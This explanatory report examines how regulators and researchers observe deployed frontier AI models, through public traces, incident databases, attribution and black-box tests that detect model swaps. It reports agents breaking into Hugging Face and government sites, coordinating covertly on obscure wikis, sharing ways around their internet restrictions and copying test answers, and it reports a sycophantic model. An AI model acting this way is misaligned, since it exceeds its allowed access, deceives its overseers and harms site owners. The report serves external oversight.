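# Observability of Frontier AI Deployments as a Basis for External Oversight

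## What outsiders can learn from a deployed AI system

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. The company that trains such a model is its developer (the "provider" in EU law). A developer knows what went into the training, how the model did in tests, who uses it and what has gone wrong. Regulators, researchers and the public initially know much less. A model's observability is how much these outsiders can find out about it, and it depends first on where the model runs and who can access it.

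### External, internal and restricted

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of American and European AI laws, calls a deployment external when a developer makes a system available to customers or the public. The Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its learned parameters and run it. The US government has assessed it without needing Z.ai's permission.

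*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The most common example is Anthropic's use of its own model, Claude. The company stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Anthropic also sells Claude, so the model is not exclusive to the company, but no customer has the arrangement that Kwon and Casper describe, in which the model can access the developer's private code and infrastructure. Developers also run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse.

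In a restricted release, the developer gives a model, or its full capabilities, only to selected outside users. For example, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Stix and colleagues take their classification scheme from the International AI Safety Report, which counts release to private customers as external deployment. That classification is reasonable, but for an outside observer, release to ten selected customers under contract is very different from release to ten million members of the public.

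Many duties depend on legal terms that divide the cases differently again. California's and New York's frontier AI laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a sale to one customer appears to be enough. EU law uses the terms "placing on the market", which means first making a model available commercially in the EU, and "putting into service". Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a summary of the report by Stix and colleagues, interprets the second term as covering internal use.

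### What counts as a signal

A signal is any observation available to people outside the developer that changes what they should believe about a model or its use. Formally, an observation E is a signal about a hypothesis H when P(E | H) differs from P(E | not H). For example, a user's post showing that a model wrote working malware is a signal about the model's safeguards, because such posts are more likely if the safeguards are weak.

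Outsiders can also learn from an absence of complaints. If millions of people have used a model for months and nobody has complained of a particular fault, the fault is probably rare or hard to notice, because users would have complained about a common and obvious one. If only the developer's staff use the model, outsiders would hear no complaints even if the fault were common and obvious, so they cannot infer anything from the absence.

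External oversight is scrutiny by people who do not answer to the developer and who can make it explain or change what it does, either directly or through others. A regulator that can fine the developer acts directly, while a researcher who publishes a flaw relies on others, such as a journalist who questions the company or a regulator who takes up the finding. The developer's own safety team does not count, even if its work is good, because management can overrule it.

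### Why a release gives so much away

Kwon and Casper claim that a release produces signals whether or not the company discloses anything. They list market entry, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Market entry is the most basic signal, since a product on sale has at least a name and a date, and a regulator who knows that a model exists can begin to ask about it. Users try the model in ways its developer never did, and some describe the results in public. Researchers can send it the same question a thousand times and publish the tally. Journalists collect individual cases and ask the company about them, and competitors have a commercial reason to look for weaknesses. Almost none of these people need more from the developer than an ordinary account.

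Customers who build products on a released model want it to stay the same, so developers ship distinct versions. This also makes the signals easier to use, because someone who tests a version in March can test it again in May if the developer still offers it. Developers face no such pressure with internal systems. Kwon and Casper describe how a company may retrain these systems, connect new tools or split them into variants without anything that looks like a launch.

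Kwon and Casper use this claim as a premise in an analysis of statutes. They do not count signals or measure how often outsiders catch a fault, so it is easy to read too much into the claim. Release makes observation possible, but someone still has to examine the system. It also exposes only the released version, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests and fitted with content filters. Good behaviour in that version is little evidence of how a version without those safeguards behaves inside the company.

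The other half of the claim, that internal deployment generates no such signals, is too strong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The first public sign of a test that was supposed to stay internal therefore came from its victim. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, expects such incidents to recur (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But a break-in reveals a system to outsiders only when it fails and the failure affects someone else. Outsiders would have learned nothing from months of ordinary internal use beforehand.

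### Four channels

Kwon and Casper's five sources fit into three channels, based on who is observing the system. Reports that developers are legally required to publish or file are a fourth channel.

| Channel | Who produces the signal | Who receives it | What must be deployed for it to exist | Does the developer control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces: complaints, posts, news stories, incident records | Users, bystanders, victims, journalists | Anyone who looks; regulators that accept complaints | A system that outsiders use, or one whose actions reach them | Very little |
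| Outside tests | Researchers, testing firms, government institutes | The tester first, then whoever the tester tells | A model that the tester can query or download; before release, a copy or access that the developer grants | Partly, through access rules and safeguards; hardly at all once weights are open |
| Market and competitor data | Customers, suppliers, investors, rivals | Analysts, rivals, regulators | Usually a product on sale; large purchases of computing power can show earlier | Partly: the developer chooses which of its own figures to publish |
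| Required reports | The developer | Regulators, and for some documents the public | It varies: release triggers transparency reports, while incident reports and summaries of internal use can arise without one | The law fixes the duty; the developer writes the content |

The last column matters most for judging how far an overseer can trust the information. Required reports reveal the most about what happens inside the company, but the developer writes them. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws require summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and they find no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories make the same complaint about Europe. They object that the heaviest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity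 to verify those declarations. Public traces do not depend on the developer's candour, but a complaint seldom explains why a model failed.

Some regulators are giving the public a direct way to report problems with AI systems. New Yorkers will be able to report suspected incidents to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). In the EU, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* describes a tool for complaints about AI systems within the remit of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

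### The laws and the bodies that apply them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not those for general-purpose models. The most capable general-purpose models are classed as models with systemic risk and carry extra duties.

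The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it or fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how developers who sign it can meet their duties under the Act.

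The United States has no equivalent federal statute, but three states have passed their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will run it. Its registration portal has been open since 10 November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* separates two groups covered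 by the law. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a basic transparency report on release and report critical incidents. Only those who also have annual revenue above $500 million must register, publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* misses this distinction and gives the revenue threshold as the test for the whole statute.

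Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent compliance audits.

Two government institutes test models but do not regulate developers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines frontier models. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which most of the literature calls by its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name matches a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains. CAISSI is part of NIST, works through voluntary agreements with developers, and concentrates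 on risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

CAISSI is in poor condition in late 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An institute that is independent of developers can still lack the freedom to publish its findings. CAISSI continues to work, however. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which CAISSI issued with two federal security agencies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*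 describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection and competition law. It can demand documents and act against a company that deceives customers about a product, including an AI product. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, a body that Trump formed to coordinate federal work on AI.

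### The overseer's task, in order

Suppose a hospital reports that an AI agent it bought has deleted patient records. An overseer first has to get the hospital's account, look for similar complaints elsewhere, and establish which model and version deleted the records. The overseer then gives the same version the same kind of task, through the interface any customer has, and counts how often it deletes files it should have left alone. Next, the overseer runs rival models on the task for comparison and uses market data to estimate how many hospitals have the product. The number of hospitals matters because a failure in one task out of ten thousand is a much bigger problem at five thousand sites than at five.

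A demand for reports works better after these steps than before them. Kwon and Casper point out that the power to obtain documents is of little use to a regulator who does not know what to request or from whom. The European Commission recently questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after news of incidents became public. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

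The overseer must weigh the developer's reply against the complaints and the test results. The developer has an interest in how the reply reads, and the complaints come only from people who chose to complain. The overseer may then issue a warning, order a deeper evaluation, impose a restriction or a fine, or take no action.

Outsiders still need to work out what they cannot learn from the deployed system. In the hospital's case, the developer's engineers may have been running the same agent for months with fewer safeguards, and may have seen it delete their own files. Neither customer complaints nor tests of the product on sale would reveal that.

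## Collecting public traces: users, bystanders, journalists and incident databases

A public trace is a record of an AI system's behaviour that people can find without asking the developer. Users leave traces when they post screenshots or complain to a consumer agency. Bystanders, who are affected by a system they didn't choose to use, leave traces when they report a damaged website. Websites also store server logs and edit histories automatically, often for years, so a trace can exist long before anyone understands what it is. Journalists and the editors of incident databases collect only some of these records.

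Public traces can take days or months to produce a result. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed a fault in a released model, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. In May 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, began posting on a public wiki. It took three months for an outsider to work out whose agents they were.

### A fault that users could see

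On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began rolling the update back, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained that the updated model was sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear and praising virtually any idea they put to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it also endorsed delusions and destructive plans. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

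Several things made this fault easy to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one complaint per million users would have meant 500 complaints. Everyone knew which product the complaints were about. Anyone who doubted a screenshot could check it by describing a bad business plan to ChatGPT and reading the answer.

OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, run before release, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with everyone else's, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had not explicitly told its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, but some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results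 over these reports.

The approval in the A/B test and the complaints both came from users. OpenAI conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A person who receives a compliment may well give it a thumbs-up, and the fault probably became obvious only when people compared screenshots and saw that the model praised everybody. An overseer should give much more weight to what users write about a model than to how highly they rate it.

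Complaints are more useful if the collector saves the whole conversation, with the date and the name of the model. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, so a tester using a blank account may not be able to reproduce behavior that a user really saw. The collector also has to separate independent accounts from reposts, since a screenshot shared by thousands of people is still only one observation.

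Users are much worse at catching faults that they cannot see in a single conversation. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice to older patients than to younger ones, each patient would see only their own answer, and few would have reason to complain.

### The posts on DseWiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. It is almost unused, with about 20 edits in the past decade. In 2026, AI agents left most of roughly 18,000 posts there. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported this on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Von Arx heads Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit.

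The agents first tried to edit a different public wiki on 11 May. They reached DseWiki on 24 May and began by posting lists of links. The volume jumped from 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. Posting stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. Most posts concerned timed research tasks in which an agent had to answer a series of questions about public statistics, such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. Many agents had received identical questions, so they could copy one another's answers. They also shared ways around their internet restrictions, which should have let them read websites but not write to them.

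A volunteer moderator noticed these posts on 2 June, while the agents were still writing them, and deleted them as spam, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is therefore wrong that nobody noticed until late August. Treating the posts as spam was sensible given what the moderator could see. The moderator had no reason to connect junk pages with a frontier AI developer, and no obvious place to report them.

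After the breach of Hugging Face, which the company itself detected first, the researchers searched the open internet for traces that other AI agents might have left, and found the posts. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, and used a script to follow up its suggestions, which included forums and early wikis. The search did not require access to OpenAI, and a regulator with a small technical team could have done it in June.

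They then rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, removed personal information and published the data for others to check. Willison turned it into a searchable database the same day. They could not recover some pages, partly because DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters. Anyone who finds traces like these should copy them at once, because a moderator tidying a website may delete the evidence in good faith.

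### Who was running the agents?

Attribution means establishing which model, and whose, produced an observed action or text. On DseWiki, this meant asking whether the agents ran on OpenAI's models and, if so, whether OpenAI or one of its customers operated them. The table lists the evidence in collusion.wiki and other explanations that an overseer would need to consider. The share of usernames comes from Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters story.

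| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| About half of the usernames refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | OpenAI's models | Anyone can type a name, and a model can be wrong about who made it |
| 98.5% of about 17,000 apparent agent edits came from internet addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses | OpenAI's models, weakly | Azure has many other customers |
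| Within minutes of an edit, ChatGPT's page-reading tool usually opened the same page; addresses that OpenAI lists for the tool made 380,901 requests in June | OpenAI's models, strongly | A customer was using OpenAI's models |
| From 21 June, visitors came from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI and from 42 others with similar browsing patterns | OpenAI knew about the posts | Staff were looking into a customer's misuse |
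| The posting stopped on 22 June | OpenAI intervened | OpenAI cut off a customer, or the task ended |
| Agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, on tasks that match no public test, and tried things that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked | OpenAI was running the agents itself | A customer with a large budget, and safeguards that failed |

The researchers acknowledged that an outside customer could have been running OpenAI's models on Azure. To compare the two possibilities, let H₁ be the hypothesis that OpenAI ran the agents itself and H₂ the hypothesis that a customer did. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence E on the odds:

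P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the Azure addresses it is close to 1, because agents of either kind would have produced them. The 98.5% figure therefore barely helps to decide between OpenAI and a customer. The requests from ChatGPT's tool are the best evidence that the models were OpenAI's, but they barely help with that choice either.

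Most of the evidence for H₁ over H₂ comes from the last row of the table. If those facts together are ten times as likely under H₁ as under H₂, someone who began at even odds should end at ten to one in favor of H₁. The ten is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a ratio. Multiplying separate ratios for the staff visits and the sudden stop would wrongly treat them as independent, because staff who discovered the posts would be likely to stop them.

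The timeline published on 4 September described the visitors' addresses as "OpenAI-related", and a later version of the report called them "employee" addresses. The later wording is probably right, but a public registry shows which organisation holds a block of addresses and does not identify the person using one. The evidence that the visitors were employees is their human-like browsing and, for the 42 other addresses, their resemblance to the first 13.

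Before OpenAI commented on the findings in detail, there was strong evidence that these were OpenAI's models and good but inconclusive evidence that OpenAI was running them itself.

The researchers could not tell from the wiki whether the tasks belonged to training or testing. They could read only what the agents had posted. OpenAI held the agents' chain of thought, the working text that a model generates before it acts, which the researchers expected would reveal much more about why the agents behaved as they did. Willison asked how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. He suggested that training might have rewarded its use until later agents started out knowing about it, but only OpenAI could confirm this.

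### What OpenAI disputed and what it confirmed

OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had declined to give it a copy. OpenAI rejected a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and it disagreed with Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, who had called the activity a hacking attempt. It also said that the German activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach, which is hard to reconcile with its first reply because OpenAI would have needed to know something about the activity to say so. In the replies that Outlook Business relays, OpenAI does not deny that the agents were its own.

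OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement, in which OpenAI describes the "wiki incident" as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment (behaviour that a developer did not intend) that it had already described in public, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed does set reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

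The statement established whose agents they were, but not whether they were in training or under test, or how many posts they had written. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). Reuters' sources said that company officials had learnt of the incident "weeks ago". The server logs suggest that some staff were reading the pages in June, about eleven weeks before the story. Both accounts could be true if the people who found the posts did not tell senior officials straight away.

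OpenAI later published a disclosure framework, and its first reports under the framework covered six more incidents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 17 September 2026). Outsiders working from public records had pushed the company to say more than it had planned. They had also needed press coverage, since OpenAI made its statement only after Reuters ran the story.

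### What happened when more people looked

Using the 4 September report, other investigators searched other websites for text from DseWiki, similar usernames, and the same unusual questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Reuters reviewed six such investigations in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, carried by The Standard. All the investigators Reuters interviewed put the number of additional sites above ten, and Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18. Reuters could not verify each claim. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal pages of two Polish technology workers. None of those sites' owners answered Reuters, and quite possibly some had not looked at their sites for years.

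Volunteers also organised on a chat server called Swarmchasers and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of their finds were a handful of posts, and they could not link most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI had mentioned "several" sites in its statement, although Axios reports that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. The statement named none of the sites, so nobody could check the volunteers' lists against it.

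This way of searching finds more of what investigators already know about. A search for strings from DseWiki will find the agents that wrote there but miss another developer's agents that used different names and worked on different questions. The number of known sites rose quickly in September because many people had started to look, so the rise does not show whether agents had become more active.

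In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), from the non-profit Transluce and several other organisations, studied another kind of public record: the results published by urlquery.net, a website that scans web addresses for security threats. They found about 30,000 scans that agents might have requested between November 2025 and September 2026. They treated the records from 6 March onwards as fairly good evidence of agents and the earlier ones as weaker evidence, because the earlier requests were simpler and harder to tie to the same source.

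The scans included attempts to break into three providers of public data. Cable and colleagues linked two of them, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not link the third, a digital library at the University of New Mexico. This restraint is good practice, since it would have been easy to blame OpenAI for all three.

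Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the attempts had succeeded, but they warned that private scans would not appear in the public records. On the day they published, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think his announcement and their findings probably overlap. If so, the public scans gave an incomplete picture of what the agents had achieved.

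Investigators can sometimes trace agents to a cloud platform without identifying the model behind them. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents tried more than 2,600 times to get information from Amap, a Chinese mapping service. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced the agents to Tencent's cloud platform. Some of them called themselves Claude, but the researchers think this was probably wrong. An agent's name for itself is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it, even though the usernames on DseWiki turned out to be accurate.

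The servers were easier to trace. All 17 message inboxes the researchers inspected led to Tencent Cloud machines in Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *'Thanks again for your help!'*. The researchers could not establish which models were running on them. A source familiar with Tencent's work told them that the company had been evaluating other firms' models, and Tencent confirmed that the activity came from external model testing. An internet address can lead an investigator to whoever rented the computer, which may not be the company that trained the model.

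Eicher and colleagues also influenced the activity they were studying. They published a preliminary report on 4 October while the agents were still running, and then saw signs that agents had read it. In response, they added hidden text to their web page inviting agents to message them. Some of the claims in that text were false, according to TechRadar. One agent replied that it was running in a restricted Tencent environment, which matched the server evidence. A regulator who tried this would have to separate the records from before and after the first contact, because the later behaviour is partly a response to the investigator.

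### Incident databases

An incident database should spare an overseer from repeating such searches. Two are widely used. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public. A submission usually links to a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies more on automation. It gathers news articles, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and labels the event an incident or a hazard.

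The monitor's handling of DseWiki illustrates the errors that automation introduces. The episode has at least three entries, each with a summary marked as AI-generated. The activity began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. Reuters had written "this spring", and the software may have supplied the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) attributes the wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face to the same agents, although the researchers who found the posts believe two separate groups were responsible.

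So one episode became three entries, two of them with the wrong year and one that merged it with a different event. The number of incidents could therefore be higher or lower than the number of entries in such a database. To tell whether incidents are becoming more common, researchers would have to go through the entries by hand, combine duplicates and split those that cover more than one event. They would also need to record the date of each event separately from the date the press reported it, which for DseWiki was more than three months later.

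Any database built on news articles inherits gaps in press coverage, and human editors who can correct a wrong year can do little about those gaps. The story about OpenAI's agents conspiring on a forgotten wiki spread widely because the company is famous and the idea is unsettling. An unknown company whose software wrongly rejects a few hundred insurance claims may get no coverage. Events in countries with few technology reporters are also likely to be missing, as are slow, undramatic harms with no single event to report.

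Coverage also affects where people look next. Eicher and colleagues observe that all earlier public cases of this kind attributed to a developer involved American companies. American agents may have misbehaved more often, but American companies had also received most of the attention, and some had published reports on their own failures. The absence of Chinese cases before October 2026 was therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers had no such problem.

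The databases remain useful as an index. An overseer who hears of a failure in one product can look for earlier failures of the same type, find the original articles and contact the people in them. An entry can establish that a type of failure has happened at least once, but overseers cannot calculate a failure rate from it because it does not record how many times the system worked properly.

### Uses that leave no public trace

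The public cannot see some of the most consequential uses of a released model. A bank might use a model to sort loan applications, or a manufacturer might use one to write the software for its machines. If the model makes mistakes, the employees who notice will probably tell their manager or the supplier. The business has reason to keep quiet, since publicity could alarm its customers, and its contract may forbid disclosure. The letter rejecting a loan applicant need not mention AI. The best record of such failures may be the developer's file of support requests, which outsiders cannot read without legal powers or the developer's consent.

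An overseer should therefore be careful about inferring that a model works well in business from the fact that few complaints come from companies, since companies, unlike consumers, generally do not post in public. The hospital in the earlier example reported that an agent had deleted its records, but another hospital might have restored a backup and said nothing.

Open-weight models cause a different difficulty. When someone downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on their own computer, Z.ai receives no requests and so has no log of what the model did. Much of the DseWiki attribution depended on OpenAI hosting its own models. The researchers could match edits with requests from ChatGPT's page-reading tool and see visits from OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could check its records to confirm their conclusion. With an open-weight model, the server addresses might lead to a rented machine and the text might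 resemble a known model's output, but thousands of people could have downloaded that model and many could have altered it, so even a fully cooperative developer could not say which of them was responsible.

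## Testing released models from outside

An overseer can check complaints about a released model with a black-box test, in which the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer could. Unlike complaints or an incident database, such a test gives a failure rate, because the tester counts successes as well as failures.

### How to run a black-box test

An overseer testing the agent that deleted a hospital's records should begin with a claim that the results could contradict, such as "this agent deletes files it should keep in fewer than one task in a thousand". The overseer should also set the number of tasks and the scoring rules before seeing any results, because a tester who sets them afterwards can easily end up reporting only the dramatic results.

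The overseer has to choose whether to test the finished product or the application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests straight to the model. Through an API, the tester can usually write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. This makes comparisons cleaner, but most people use the product. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the Grok model with an altered system prompt. Tests through an API would probably not have detected these changes.

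Test tasks should resemble real ones, so the hospital's own requests would be the best source. Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are easy to obtain, but a developer may have trained the model on them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) also points out that short-answer benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask models to do.

Scoring is simple when a computer can check the result, such as whether a file still exists. If the task is to give medical advice, a doctor has to read the answers, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

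The tester needs to run each task several times because a model can answer the same request differently. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to several API services with randomness turned off. The answers never exactly matched those the same models gave on the researchers' own machines. A single odd answer is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

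The tester should record the date, the version name, the system prompt, the temperature, the agent's tools and its budget of tokens (words or pieces of words). These details can change a score noticeably. CAISI, the American testing institute since renamed CAISSI, tends to measure lower scores than other evaluators on a popular coding benchmark. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) attributes this to differences in system prompts, token budgets and the software around the model.

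### Has somebody changed the model?

A version name does not guarantee that customers are getting the same model as before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A company may also change a model deliberately, for example by quantising it (storing its learned parameters, or weights, less precisely) to save money.

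Gao and colleagues treated the detection of such changes as a statistical problem. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from a reference, such as the published weights running on a trusted computer, or the same API a month earlier. The other comes from the service under test. The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculated a distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

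D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two reference answers to a prompt, s and s′ are two answers from the service, k is the number of matching positions, and E is the average. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 12 on average, D is zero. If that average is only 9, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, and the service is probably running something different.

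The tester still has to check whether chance could explain D. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester declares a difference. This rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

The test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. Each audit cost under a dollar. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. They used a stricter false-alarm level of 1% for these audits, so they would expect fewer than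 one false alarm across all 31.

A difference in wording does not necessarily mean that a model is worse. The distance between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their coding accuracy (R² = 0.39). An overseer concerned with safety would need to follow a positive result by testing the behaviour in question.

### Companies that try to hide a swap

The 2024 test works best when a company uses a different model for every answer. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help much either, since they gave their family name but were rarely right about their size. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

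Later methods are better at detecting partial swaps. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the problem that honest companies run the same model with different temperatures and other settings. These settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The tester runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates

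z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is how surprising the answer's t-th token is to the claimed model, Hₜ is the average surprise at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. The tester picks the temperature that brings the batch's z scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. More of these than an honest service would produce suggests a swap.

On 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed in one of the other three settings, where the substitute was an older model from the same family, served on its developer's own platform. Even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers, the method detected it only 7% of the time. The method requires the claimed model's weights,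 so outside testers can't use it to check GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

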